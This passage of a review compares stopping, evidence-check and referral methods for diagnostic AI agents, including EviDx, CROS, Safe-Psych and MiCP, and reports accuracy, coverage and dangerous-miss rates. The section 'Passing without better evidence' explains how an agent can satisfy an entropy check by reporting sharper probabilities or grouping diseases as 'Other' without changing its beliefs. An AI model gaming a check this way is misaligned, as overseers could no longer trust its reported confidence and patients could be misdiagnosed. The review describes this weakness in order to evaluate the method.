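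### EviDx: adding a check on coverage

Zeng and colleagues designed EviDx on the premise that a model can be confident before it has looked at much of the record. Their outside check therefore requires low uncertainty and a minimum amount of searching. A case runs as follows:

1. A language model sorts the case text into a structured record, with sections for history, symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging. It then compares its draft with the original to catch omissions.
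2. The diagnosing model sees a menu of the available sections. On each step it requests patient data, asks a second model to search medical reference texts, or tries to finish.
3. With every request, it must report its current list of diseases with probabilities that add up to one.
4. When it tries to finish, a program calculates the entropy H of that list, the same measure of uncertainty that information gain uses. The program also calculates coverage V, the share of available sections that the model has queried.
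5. If H is below its limit and V is above its minimum, the program accepts the diagnosis. Otherwise it explains what fell short, and the model has to continue.

The limits relax so that a difficult case cannot trap the agent. With t for the step number:

`entropy limit = starting limit + 0.05 · max(0, t − 5)`

`minimum coverage = max(0.1, starting minimum − 0.01 · max(0, t − 10))`

Relaxing the limit eventually makes the entropy check meaningless for short lists. By step 50, the limit is 2.25 bits above its starting value. Four equally likely diseases have an entropy of 2 bits, so an agent that cannot tell which of the four is right would pass.

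### What the check changed

Zeng and colleagues ran seven models on 100 cases from each of three collections, with and without the check. The agent first named the disease unaided and then chose from a list of options. These are the results for published case challenges from the JAMA medical journals:

| Model | Open-ended, without and with the check | Multiple choice, without and with the check | Blocked attempts to finish |
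|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% → 50% | 62% → 66% | 63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% → 44% | 59% → 63% | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40% → 43% | 56% → 58% | 15 |
| GLM-5 | 21% → 25% | 57% → 57% | 67 |
| Ministral3-8B | 23% → 24% | 45% → 46% | 125 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% → 10% | 30% → 44% | 492 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2% → 3% | 29% → 31% | 159 |

With 100 cases, most of these gains are too small to distinguish from chance. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 4.6's four-point gain in open-ended diagnosis runs from −4 to +12. Qwen3-8B's 14-point gain in multiple choice is better supported, with an interval from 6 to 23. Across all three collections and both kinds of answer, only four of the 42 comparisons with and without the check have intervals entirely above zero. Still, none of the 42 shows a loss, and the average gain is 3.3 points. The check therefore probably has a small benefit, though it's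 hard to be sure for any particular model.

The largest gain was on DiagnosisArena, a collection of journal cases, where DeepSeek-V3.2's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 29% to 47%. This is surprising because the check blocked the model only 21 times in 100 cases. If the blocks alone caused the gain, nearly every one would have had to turn a wrong answer into a right one, yet open-ended accuracy on the same cases rose by only two points. Variation between runs may explain part of the gain. The instructions may also contribute, since they warn the model about the check and could change its behaviour before any block occurs.

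In the published example, a patient had hidden bleeding from the gut caused by a Meckel's diverticulum, a pouch in the small intestine present from birth. A scan designed to find such pouches had come back negative. Without the check, Ministral3-8B relied on the negative scan and gave the wrong diagnosis. With the check, the program blocked the model's first attempt to finish because entropy was 1.16, above the limit of 1.15, and coverage was only 0.35. The model then reviewed the patient's symptoms by body system, tried again with an entropy of 0.88, and gave the right diagnosis.

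The block delayed a wrong answer, but it's less clear that new evidence corrected it. In the published timeline, the model had already retrieved an endoscopy report describing the pouch, and the reference search had linked that finding to Meckel's diverticulum. The extra steps may have helped mainly by making the model reconsider the evidence it had. If the model had tried to finish one step later, the entropy limit would have risen to 1.20, and only the coverage rule would have stopped it.

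Small models had trouble with a more basic step, making requests in the required format. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had no format failures, while Llama3.1-8B had more than 500. In one case, Llama wrote ordinary prose instead of a valid request until an automatic message prompted it to correct the format. The check later stopped it from ending the case early, and it retrieved the family history, which contained the necessary clue. It still confused two inherited cholesterol disorders, because the check could make it look at the evidence but couldn't supply the knowledge to interpret it.

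### Passing without better evidence

EviDx calculates entropy from the probabilities that the model reports, and the model can change those without new evidence. The instructions include the rule that the program will block a diagnosis if the probabilities are "too flat", so the model can pass the check by reporting sharper ones.

The agent can also regroup the diseases. The woman's original differential (muscular pain 0.5, heart attack 0.3, embolism 0.2) has an entropy of 1.49 bits. If the agent reports the two dangerous diseases together as "Other", the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.5, and entropy falls to 1.00 bit. That would pass a limit of 1.15, although the agent's beliefs haven't changed. The sample requests in EviDx's instructions use an "Other" category, so this could easily happen by accident.

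Zeng and colleagues' own figures suggest that falling entropy is a poor sign of progress. They divided each model's average entropy during a case by its starting entropy. On the JAMA cases, the ratio was 0.57 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.86 for GPT-5.2, so Llama narrowed its list of possible diagnoses much more. But Llama got only 3% of open-ended diagnoses right, compared with 44% for GPT-5.2. They acknowledge that a lower ratio doesn't imply a correct diagnosis.

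Even honest probabilities can mislead an entropy rule, because entropy ignores which disease is which. Using the probabilities from the earlier chest pain example and the limit of 1.15 from the Meckel's case, the entropy rule and the threshold approach disagree twice:

| Evidence so far | Chance of embolism | Entropy in bits | Entropy rule | Threshold approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin normal | 27% | 1.09 | Allows the agent to stop | Scan |
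| CT scan shows a clot | 69% | 1.18 | Blocks the diagnosis | Treat |

After the normal troponin, the agent could stop and diagnose muscular pain even though the chance of a clot is more than one in four. After the scan, the rule would prevent the agent from giving a diagnosis that already justifies treatment.

The coverage rule partly guards against the first error, since an agent that has ordered only one blood test has seen little of the record. But the rule counts sections regardless of what they contain. Suppose the woman's record has ten sections and the rule requires four. An agent that has taken the history, seen the ECG and found the clot on the scan has covered only three, so it can't finish until it reads another section, even if that section just lists her allergies. An agent that has read her allergies, family history, medicines and past operations would satisfy the rule without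 ordering any tests.

In EviDx, an irrelevant request uses up only a step, because the results already exist. In a clinic, a minimum-coverage rule could lead to extra blood samples or scans for a patient whose diagnosis is already clear. The results table reports blocked attempts but not the additional requests that followed, so the number of extra requests behind the small gain in accuracy is unknown. A clinic would also have no fixed list of sections to count. In EviDx, the sections that contain results are known only because the patient's doctors have finished their work.

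### Checking the evidence against rival diagnoses

A better check would ask whether the evidence bears on the diseases still in contention. *Evidence-Grounded Iterative Reasoning for the Diagnosis of Diffuse Cystic Lung Diseases* (2026) sets four conditions for accepting a diagnosis:

- A finding on the CT scan supports the leading diagnosis.
- Some evidence counts against the leading diagnosis, or counts for or against the second-ranked one.
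- The evidence doesn't favour the second-ranked diagnosis over the leading one.
- The top two diagnoses have kept the same order since the previous round.

This rule works well when applied loosely to the woman with chest pain. After a normal troponin, muscular pain still ranks first, but embolism replaces heart attack in second place, and this change in order means the agent must continue. If it then asked about something irrelevant, it would still have no evidence about embolism and would fail the check again. The natural next step would be the scan, or at least a D-dimer. The rule's weakness is that it considers only the top two diseases and ignores a dangerous one in third place. In the main experiments it also allows only two rounds, after which the system reports its leading diagnosis and marks it as uncertain.

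*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) stops when two parts of the system agree on the diagnosis and a controller finds no specific rival diagnosis left to challenge. It uses no confidence threshold, and it doesn't treat running out of questions as a sign of certainty. Agreement could be weak evidence if both parts rely on the same model and overlook the same disease. *MedTRACE* (2026) combines several of these ideas by requiring sufficient evidence, stable probabilities and no unresolved contradictions. It passes the case to a person if confidence is low, too much evidence conflicts or it reaches its limit.

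Feng and colleagues provide the most detailed test of a check on relevance. In their system, EVD-Harness, the model proposes a diagnosis, then a separate prompt has it explain which findings favour that diagnosis over its competitors and what missing information could change the choice. The explanation must quote the patient's record. The system accepts the diagnosis only if a program confirms that every quotation is an exact copy and the review finds no remaining gap. The model also gets reference pages, built from other published cases, on how to tell similar diseases apart.

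| Model | Accuracy, alone and with EVD-Harness | Answered too early | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% → 75.6% | 50.2% → 14.9% | 2.7% → 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9% → 68.4% | 22.3% → 17.8% | 39.3% → 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% → 85.3% | 11.3% → 10.9% | 59.8% → 8.4% |

These gains are far larger than those from EviDx's check, but the review of the evidence accounts for only part of them. On a subset of 200 cases, Qwen3.8-27B answered too early 15% of the time with the full system, 19.5% without the review, and 47% without the reference pages. The pages, which show which findings separate two diseases, apparently did more to prevent early answers than requiring the model to defend its choice.

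Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, reached 75% on the same subset without the review or the reference pages, so most of its gain came from the rest of the system. One possible cause is that EVD-Harness shows the model only its last two actions. Feng and colleagues intended this limit to keep a long run of "wait" actions from encouraging more waiting.

Waiting carries no penalty in this experiment because the next finding arrives automatically and the correct diagnosis is always among the ten options. An agent in EDBench-CP would have to choose and pay for a test each time its evidence failed the check, and the test might return no result.

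## Limiting errors by referring uncertain cases to a clinician

An agent that keeps failing an evidence check can only keep making requests, which doesn't help when the decisive test is unavailable or the agent can't interpret the result. If the agent then has to give a diagnosis when it reaches its limit on turns or tests, that diagnosis would be close to a guess. Instead, the agent or a program that supervises it could choose on every turn whether to diagnose, make another request, or refer the patient to a clinician.

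An agent that is still uncertain should keep testing if an available test could resolve the doubt, and otherwise refer the case to a clinician. After a normal troponin result, the woman with chest pain still has a 27% chance of an embolism. The agent should order a CT scan, or refer her if the scanner is out of order.

### Selective error and coverage

Once an agent can refer patients, its accuracy depends on which ones it keeps. Selective error is the error rate among the cases the agent diagnoses itself, and coverage is the share of all cases that it diagnoses itself:

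`selective error = wrong diagnoses / cases diagnosed`

`coverage = cases diagnosed / all cases`

An agent that diagnoses 5 obvious cases out of 100 and refers the other 95 may have a selective error of zero, but clinicians still do nearly all the work. Selective error therefore means little unless researchers also report coverage. Multiplying the two gives the share of all patients who get a wrong diagnosis from the agent.

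Raising coverage, the share of cases the agent handles itself, usually raises its error rate on those cases because it takes on harder ones. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) describes a system that recommends seizure medicines and can hand over patients when its confidence is low. In one group of patients, the share of its top recommendations that were exact matches fell from 94% at 33% coverage to 86% at 56% coverage.

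### How CROS decides

Wu and Rus designed CROS (Clinical Risk-constrained Optimal Stopping) to keep selective error, the error rate on cases the agent diagnoses itself, below a cap and coverage, the share of cases it diagnoses itself, above a minimum. Foo and Chang's optimal stopping rule minimises expected loss and doesn't guarantee either limit.

CROS doesn't choose any tests. A diagnostic agent does that, and CROS decides what happens to the agent's current diagnosis:

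1. The agent gives a probability for each of nine causes of abdominal pain and proposes the next test.
2. A separate model, the risk ranker, estimates the probability r that the agent's leading diagnosis is wrong. Its inputs include the agent's nine probabilities, the cost of the tests so far, the share of requests that returned nothing, and the agent's own score for whether to stop.
3. If r is no higher than a threshold τ, CROS accepts the diagnosis and the episode ends.
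4. If r is higher than τ, the agent's proposed test goes ahead and the cycle repeats.
5. If r is still higher than τ after h tests, CROS refers the patient. The number h is called the horizon.

A threshold τ and a horizon h define a policy. In one of the policies Wu and Rus report, τ = 0.33 and h = 3, so the agent accepts a diagnosis if its estimated risk of error is at most 33% and refers the patient to a clinician if three tests don't bring the risk that low.

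Even if the ranker's estimates were perfect, this policy would make the same mistake about the woman with chest pain as EviDx's entropy rule, because a cap on the error rate counts a missed embolism the same as a missed muscle strain. After a normal troponin result, muscular pain has a probability of 68%, so the risk of error is 32% and CROS would accept that diagnosis despite the possible embolism.

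### Testing a frozen policy

Wu and Rus divided their 1,834 patients with abdominal pain into separate groups. They trained the agent and the ranker on 935 patients and used 165 to design the policies. Combining 13 horizons with 10 levels of coverage gave them 130 candidate policies. They set aside 367 patients for a formal test, called calibration, and 367 for a final evaluation.

Researchers have to freeze the policy before anyone looks at the correct diagnoses in the calibration group. If they tried all 130 candidates on those patients and kept the best, a bad policy could pass by luck. The ranker doesn't have to be accurate for the test to be valid, because a poor ranker should produce policies that fail the test.

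The test asks whether selective error is at most 25% and coverage at least 70% in the population from which the patients came. Suppose the policy diagnoses M of n patients itself and gets E of them wrong. Each requirement has its own p-value:

`p_error = probability of E or fewer errors in M diagnoses, if the true error rate is 25%`

`p_coverage = probability of M or more diagnoses in n patients, if the true coverage is 70%`

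p_error and p_coverage both come from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a series of biased coin tosses. A small p_error is evidence that the true error rate is below 25%, and a small p_coverage is evidence that the true coverage is above 70%.

In one reported test, the policy diagnosed 282 of the 367 patients and got 48 of them wrong.

| Requirement | Observed | Expected at the boundary | p-value |
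|---|---|---|---|
| Selective error at most 25% | 48 of 282 wrong (17.0%) | 70.5 wrong | 0.00085 |
| Coverage at least 70% | 282 of 367 diagnosed (76.8%) | 257 diagnosed | 0.0021 |

The policy's overall p-value is the larger of the two, 0.0021, so it passes at the usual level of 0.05. Coverage is the binding condition because the evidence for it is weaker. The margin isn't large in terms of patients. With the other count unchanged, the policy would still have passed with up to 58 errors or as few as 272 diagnoses.

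CROS takes the larger p-value because a policy is unacceptable if it fails either requirement. For example, a policy that diagnoses only 40 of the 367 patients and gets one wrong has a p_error of about 0.0001 but a p_coverage of almost 1. Taking the smaller value would approve this policy even though it refers the other 327 patients. Taking the larger one keeps the chance of approving an unacceptable policy at 5% or less, because the test for a requirement the policy fails would have to give a false positive.

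### Results on abdominal pain

The main results come from a slight variant, CROS-Mix, which picks one of three frozen policies at random for each patient. Mixing can achieve a balance of error, coverage and cost that no single policy on the list offers. CROS-Mix also passed the calibration test, with 51 errors in 280 diagnoses and an overall p-value of 0.0044.

The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with code adapted from LA-CDM. Wu and Rus recorded its diagnoses and proposed tests for each patient once, then applied every stopping rule to the same recordings. The differences below therefore come only from the decision to stop, continue or refer. These are the results for the 367 evaluation patients:

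| Stopping rule | Selective error | Coverage | Wrong diagnoses per 100 patients | Tests per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written history only | 28.3% | 100% | 28.3 | 0 |
| Agent's own stopping | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8 | 1.53 |
| Agent's own stopping, with referral at low confidence | 23.2% | 77.4% | 18.0 | 1.53 |
| Agent's highest disease probability in place of the ranker | 18.5% | 78.2% | 14.5 | 0 |
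| CROS-Mix | 16.9% | 78.8% | 13.3 | 0.68 |
| All 12 tests | 34.3% | 100% | 34.3 | 12 |

Compared with letting the agent decide when to stop, CROS-Mix nearly halved selective error and used fewer than half as many tests. But much of that gain comes from being allowed to refer a fifth of the patients to a clinician. A fairer baseline lets the agent decide when to stop but also refers patients. Against that baseline, CROS-Mix lowered selective error by 6.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 10.5).

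The rule in the fourth row orders no tests and uses the agent's highest disease probability as a simple measure of risk, yet its selective error was only 1.6 points higher than that of CROS-Mix. It failed the calibration test (p = 0.50), so some of its success in the evaluation group may be luck. Still, the small difference suggests that most of the benefit came from choosing which patients to refer rather than from the tests.

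The ranker is better than the agent at recognising wrong diagnoses. Its area under the curve was 0.853, compared with 0.715 for the agent's highest probability and 0.552 for the agent's stop score, which is barely better than chance. Removing the ranker's information about turns, costs, delays and missing results lowered its area under the curve only to 0.852. Its advantage probably comes from information about which diseases the agent favours, since it can learn that the agent is often wrong when it names a particular disease.

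### When more tests led to more errors

When Wu and Rus forced the agent to continue through all 12 tests, its error rate rose from 28.3% (104 wrong diagnoses) to 34.3% (126). The patients were the same at every stage, so the rise can't be due to harder cases staying in the sample longer.

| Tests requested | Error rate | Latest requests that returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.3% | |
| 1 | 27.5% | 66.5% |
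| 3 | 30.8% | 61.6% |
| 5 | 29.2% | 65.9% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 74.9% |
| 10 | 36.5% | 72.5% |
| 12 | 34.3% | 67.8% |

One likely reason is that most requests returned nothing, so the agent's input grew longer without adding much about the patient. Feng and colleagues found that even text with no new information can affect a model's decisions. When they added a repeated finding to one copy of a case and an irrelevant sentence to another, the model's next response differed in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons.

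Missing results are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. After the full workup, the agent misdiagnosed 41.9% of patients with a recorded result for lipase (a blood test for pancreatitis) and 30.8% of those without one. The pattern was the same for liver tests. This doesn't prove that the results misled the agent, because patients whose doctors order these tests differ from other patients.

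Real findings can also mislead models. Feng and colleagues added findings that pointed to a wrong disease, and strongly misleading ones lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than weakly misleading ones. Such findings shifted models towards the wrong disease even when they were added after the evidence was sufficient.

The agent also had little to gain from testing. It started with a written history from the discharge notes, which contained the name of at least one of the nine conditions in 79 of the 367 evaluation cases. Removing those names raised the error rate to 29.7% without tests and 36.5% with all of them, so the higher error rate with testing doesn't depend on the names. The agent's training may also have contributed, because LA-CDM penalizes each test, and an agent that normally stops after one or two has probably had little practice with long records.

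More evidence can improve diagnosis, so it would be wrong to conclude that it generally does harm. In the multi-turn benchmark by Fang and colleagues, models changed wrong answers to right ones up to 10.6 times as often as right answers to wrong ones. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) had 32 models work through 20 blood cancer cases in three rounds. Models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.69). Of 307 diagnoses that were fully correct in the first round, 156 no longer were by the third, but the required answer had become more specific. A model that correctly named the type of leukaemia in the first round had to give its genetic subtype and risk group in the third.

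### Why CROS does not yet guarantee anything

Wu and Rus describe their results as exploratory because they had already seen the correct diagnoses for both groups of 367 patients while developing the method. Freezing the policy afterwards doesn't turn those patients into unseen test data. The p-values of 0.0021 and 0.0044 therefore describe how the policies performed on these patients, and a guarantee would require testing on new patients.

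The design is also unstable. The researchers redivided the 1,100 development patients 20 times, retraining the ranker and redesigning the policies each time. CROS-Mix met both requirements in only 6 of the 20 attempts, and in 5 attempts no mixture could meet the design targets. A single policy without random mixing met both requirements in 15. The single policy may be the better choice, even though it cost slightly more in the main results.

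Even a valid pass would apply only to the error rate across all patients, not to the rate for each disease. CROS-Mix made just 3 errors in 85 appendicitis diagnoses, but it was wrong in 9 of the 18 patients with diverticulitis whom it diagnosed and in all 10 of those with nonspecific abdominal pain. Without the appendicitis cases, its selective error in this run would rise from 16.3% to 21.7%. The same policy could therefore have a much higher error rate at a hospital that sees less appendicitis.

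The data came from one hospital, and the agent was one small model trained once. A stronger agent might gain more from its tests, which would change the best threshold and horizon. Anyone who replaced the agent would need to repeat the calibration, because the guarantee covers the whole policy, including the model.

### Letting the model choose

A much simpler approach is to tell the model that it may ask for more information or decline to answer. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Safe-Psych, a benchmark of 1,048 case notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Two psychiatrists judged whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis and, if so, which section first made it sufficient. A third settled disagreements.

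The model reads the note one section at a time, starting with the symptoms. It can diagnose, ask for clarification or abstain. Asking for clarification brings the next section, and a diagnosis ends the case. Having separate options to ask and abstain distinguishes doubt that more information may resolve from doubt that leads the model to withhold a diagnosis. MediQ, for example, offers only a choice between answering and asking.

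Presacan and colleagues also gave models the complete note and told them to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient. The table shows the results for four models, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Diagnosed despite insufficient evidence | Abstained despite sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Med42-v2-8B | 91.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 69.0% | 20.7% |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 24.0% | 58.3% |

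Mistral looks much safer than GPT-5.4 in the middle column mainly because it abstains more often. It is not much better at telling insufficient cases from sufficient ones. It abstained in 76% of insufficient cases and 58% of sufficient ones, a gap of 18 points, while GPT-5.4 abstained in 30% and 14%, a gap of about 15. Reporting selective error without coverage would hide this difference in how often the models answer.

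When the notes arrived in sections, explicit instructions to ask or abstain also reduced premature diagnoses but led models to leave many diagnosable patients without a diagnosis. Without being told to ask, GPT-5.4 requested clarification at the first section in only about a quarter of the cases where the psychiatrists' labels called for it.

The percentages for notes with insufficient evidence are less certain because only about 9% of the notes fell into that group. The psychiatrists also disagreed about whether the evidence was sufficient in roughly 10% of cases. But Safe-Psych includes a human judgement of whether abstaining was right, whereas CROS counts a referral only as a case the agent didn't diagnose.

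Giving a model the option to ask a question, as well as to diagnose or refer, can make its remaining diagnoses less reliable. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on 200 situations, made by presenting each of 50 synthetic patients at four levels of completeness. In one version, the model could diagnose or abstain. In the other, it could diagnose, refer, or ask one question before choosing between diagnosing and referring.

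| Options | Correct diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | No diagnosis | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose or abstain | 105 | 32 | 63 | 23% |
| Diagnose, ask or refer | 78 | 30 | 92 | 28% |

The third option avoided 14 of the original 32 wrong diagnoses, but it also lost 43 of the 105 correct ones. New correct and wrong diagnoses in other cases partly offset these changes. Some of the loss came from the rules of the experiment, because Yang and Wu recorded a case as unresolved if Qwen asked for more information when none was left, which happened in half of the complete cases. A model that can't tell when it has enough evidence may not use an extra option well.

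### MiCP: sharing an error budget across turns

Another way to control errors is to return a short list of answers instead of one. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called MiCP. On each turn, the model answers the question 15 times, and a program groups answers with the same meaning. If the answers agree closely enough, MiCP stops and returns every answer that was common enough on any turn so far. If the model reaches the last turn without enough agreement, the list also includes "Can't Answer".

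The user sets an error budget, such as 10%. At least 90% of the time, the list must contain the correct answer, or "Can't Answer" if none of the model's attempts was correct. Each turn is another chance to stop too soon, so a 10% risk on each of three turns could add up to almost 30%. MiCP therefore divides the budget among the turns, for example 2% on the first, 3% on the second and 5% on the third. The real formula also accounts for how many questions the model can answer by each turn, and MiCP searches for a good division on a separate set of questions.

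Zhou and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the share of lists that meet this requirement, not the share of cases an agent diagnoses itself. MiCP met its target almost everywhere on five collections of general questions, using an average of between 1.8 and 3.0 of the three available turns. These experiments did not test it on patients.

A list could suit diagnosis well. A doctor who saw "muscular pain or pulmonary embolism" would know to scan the woman with chest pain, whereas CROS might accept muscular pain alone. But the list has to be short to be useful, and the average length of MiCP's lists ranged from 2 answers to 43, depending on the model and the questions. MiCP also sets no minimum for how often the model must give a usable answer, so a system using it could keep referring cases to clinicians.

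### What referral costs clinicians

In CROS, a referral costs 10 units, a CT scan 12 and an MRI 20. Wu and Rus chose these figures to compare policies and didn't measure them in a hospital. With these figures, CROS-Mix costs 5.57 units per patient, compared with 8.14 when the agent decides for itself when to stop. CROS-Mix loses this advantage when a referral costs about 22 units. But this calculation leaves out the cost of wrong diagnoses, which are more than twice as common when the agent decides for itself.

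For every 100 patients, CROS-Mix refers 21 to a clinician and results in 17.5 fewer wrong diagnoses than letting the agent decide when to stop. That is about 1.2 referrals for each error avoided, which is worthwhile if clinicians diagnose the referred patients correctly. Referral can be much less efficient. For example, the rule that Zhang and colleagues tested would mostly refer patients whom the agent had diagnosed correctly.

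Clinicians also make mistakes, so referring a case helps only if the clinician is right where the agent is wrong. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) examined this in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, using radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. An AI system was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists 91.9%, and radiologists who saw the AI's output 92.3%. A program that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist did no better than the AI alone. When it could also refer a case to a radiologist who saw the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases referred.

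The size of that gain should be confirmed on a larger set of real readings, because Sun and colleagues had to pool several radiologists into one average reader and simulated the effect of AI guidance in their two larger datasets. Still, the result suggests that what accompanies a referral matters. The router did just as well when it was given only the abnormality in question, so it may mainly have learned which reader is best at each abnormality.

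A referral without an explanation can create extra work. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that health workers may have to reconstruct the reasoning behind an opaque system's output. A diagnostic agent could reduce this work by passing on its requests for information and the replies. Yang and Wu point out that needless referrals can also delay care. A clinician with a long queue has less time for the patients who need attention most.

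In the system described in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a physician authorises every medical decision. The agent interviews the patient and writes a clinical note, which a primary care physician reviews later. Because a physician is involved in every case, the agent's coverage is zero by CROS's definition, but it may still save clinicians time if reviewing a note is quicker than interviewing the patient. To measure the burden on clinicians, researchers would therefore need to record how long each referral takes as well as the number of referrals. Neither CROS nor Safe-Psych records the time.

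## Effects on patient safety

An agent's mistakes in requesting evidence and deciding when to stop can harm patients if someone acts on its answer, and accuracy scores leave out much of this harm. If the agent stops too early with a woman who has chest pain, she may go home with a clot in her lung. If it keeps ordering scans after the diagnosis is clear, she gets extra radiation and waits longer for treatment.

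| Agent's error | Possible harm | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stops before the decisive test and misses an embolism | The clot goes untreated | One wrong answer, the same as confusing reflux with muscle strain |
| Wastes turns on repeated requests | Treatment starts late | None if the final answer is right |
| Orders a scan that couldn't change the diagnosis | Radiation, cost, and chance findings that lead to more tests | None |
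| Diagnoses an embolism that isn't there | Blood thinners cause bleeding | One wrong answer |
| Gives the right diagnosis without the tests that support it | A doctor repeats the workup or treats on a guess | None, since it counts as a success |

Suppose 16 of 100 patients with chest pain have a disease that could kill them within hours. A hasty agent and a cautious one each diagnose 80 of the 100 correctly.

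| | Hasty agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous diseases missed | 8 of 16 (50%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| Errors among the other 84 patients | 12 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The hasty agent leaves six more people with an untreated dangerous disease than the cautious agent does. The cautious agent could still do harm, because its 18 other errors might all be false alarms that lead to needless scans and drugs. A useful safety report would therefore include both misses and false alarms.

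### Dangerous misses in EDBench-CP

Wu and colleagues measure the misses with what they call the dangerous-miss rate:

`dangerous-miss rate = time-critical patients whose diagnosis scored 1 or 2 out of 5 / all time-critical patients`

The time-critical diseases are heart attack, pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and cardiac tamponade (fluid pressing on the heart). Each can kill quickly, has an urgent treatment, and can usually be confirmed or excluded with tests available to the agent. Of the 400 test patients, 139 had one of these as their main diagnosis: 88 heart attacks, 40 embolisms, 7 dissections and 4 pneumothoraces.

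| Model (text input) | Average score | Dangerous misses among 139 patients | Dangerous-miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.33 | 42 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.25 | 34 | 24.5% |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 | 3.08 | 36 | 25.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 3.03 | 48 | 34.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.98 | 49 | 35.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.97 | 55 | 39.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.91 | 52 | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.86 | 56 | 40.3% |
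| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.82 | 50 | 36.0% |
| Lingshu-32B | 2.73 | 63 | 45.3% |

Qwen3.8-27B had the best average score and the lowest median bill ($105), but it missed eight more time-critical patients than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a difference that could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that an average score would hide which models are safe, but ranking the models by average score or by missed time-critical patients gives quite similar results (rank correlation about 0.88). This is partly because the 139 time-critical patients count towards both measures. The average score is more useful for ranking the models than for judging how unsafe they are, because a reader couldn't tell from a score of 3.33 that the agent had missed three in ten dangerous diseases.

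Among the 9,302 patients in the full collection, about 16% had a time-critical main diagnosis. If Qwen3.8-27B's miss rate held for all of these cases, it would miss a time-critical diagnosis in about five of every 100 patients in the collection. The true figure could be higher because embolism, the easiest disease for the agents, makes up 29% of the time-critical cases in the test set but 19% in the full collection.

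Across the ten agents, accuracy was lower for STEMI, the type of heart attack that an ECG is most expected to reveal, than for embolism (45.0% versus 74.8%). Wu and colleagues gave nine of the models the ECG trace as an image, in addition to the machine's written report. This changed the outcome in 82 of 360 STEMI episodes, some for better and some for worse, but accuracy stayed at 45.0%.

Even the model with the lowest dangerous-miss rate, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, missed an aortic dissection in one case when it was given only text. The patient was a 62-year-old man with sharp pain on the right side of his chest. With the ECG image, the model suspected an embolism, ordered a CT angiogram and found the dissection. With text alone, it followed the ECG machine's reading of a possible old heart attack, ordered troponin twice, did no imaging beyond a chest X-ray, and diagnosed musculoskeletal pain.

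The dangerous-miss rate has weaknesses. A diagnosis list that names the dangerous disease only as a secondary diagnosis scores 3, which doesn't count as a dangerous miss, so an agent could lower its rate by adding heart attack, embolism and dissection to every list. The rate also doesn't include false alarms. Hulu-Med had a low rate but was also the model that kept reordering unavailable CT angiograms. The simulator refused them, but a hospital might have performed the first one, exposing the patient to radiation and contrast dye.

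The dangerous-miss rate depends less on the grader than accuracy does. When a physician and two versions of the automatic grader marked the same 400 answers, accuracy varied by up to 12.5 percentage points and the dangerous-miss rate by only 2.2.

### Missing evidence or misreading it

An agent that stops later will make fewer errors only if it can interpret the extra evidence. Wu and colleagues can separate failures to gather evidence from failures to interpret it because they also scored each model once with only the opening information and once with the full record. When the models ordered their own tests, most achieved between two fifths and four fifths of the improvement that the full record gave them.

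The models' blind scores were close together, and the spread roughly doubled when they had the full record. The models therefore differ more in how well they combine evidence than in what they can guess from the patient's story. Given the full record, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-20b did about as well as the best models, but they lost most of that advantage when they had to order tests. Making better requests or deciding better when to stop could help these two a good deal.

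In 45% of the failed episodes, the same model also failed when it had the full record. Even perfect choices about what to request and when to stop might therefore have corrected only about 55% of the failures.

That split is approximate. The full-record prompt allowed at most two sentences of reasoning, and longer reasoning might have prevented some failures. Models' answers also vary between attempts, so some of the apparent benefit of the full record may be due to chance. The 45% covers failures on all diseases, so the share among dangerous misses could be different.

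The persistent errors were mostly errors of interpretation. In about 40% of the persistent failures, models diagnosed more disease than the patient had, or fixed on heart failure, an abnormal laboratory value or another organ system. The next most common error was to label chest pain "undifferentiated" when its cause was clear. Requiring the agent to gather more evidence would do little to help a model that gives one striking result too much weight. The model would have to interpret evidence better, or somebody else would have to check its conclusion.

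### Four emergency physicians on the same cases

The four emergency physicians recruited by Wu and colleagues correctly diagnosed 36.8% of the 307 usable cases, while Qwen3.8-27B, given ECG images, correctly diagnosed 57.0%. The gap in dangerous misses was smaller and varied greatly by physician.

| Physician | Time-critical patients | Missed by the physician | Missed by Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
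| A | 23 | 6 (26.1%) | 10 (43.5%) |
| B | 39 | 10 (25.6%) | 8 (20.5%) |
| C | 24 | 12 (50.0%) | 5 (20.8%) |
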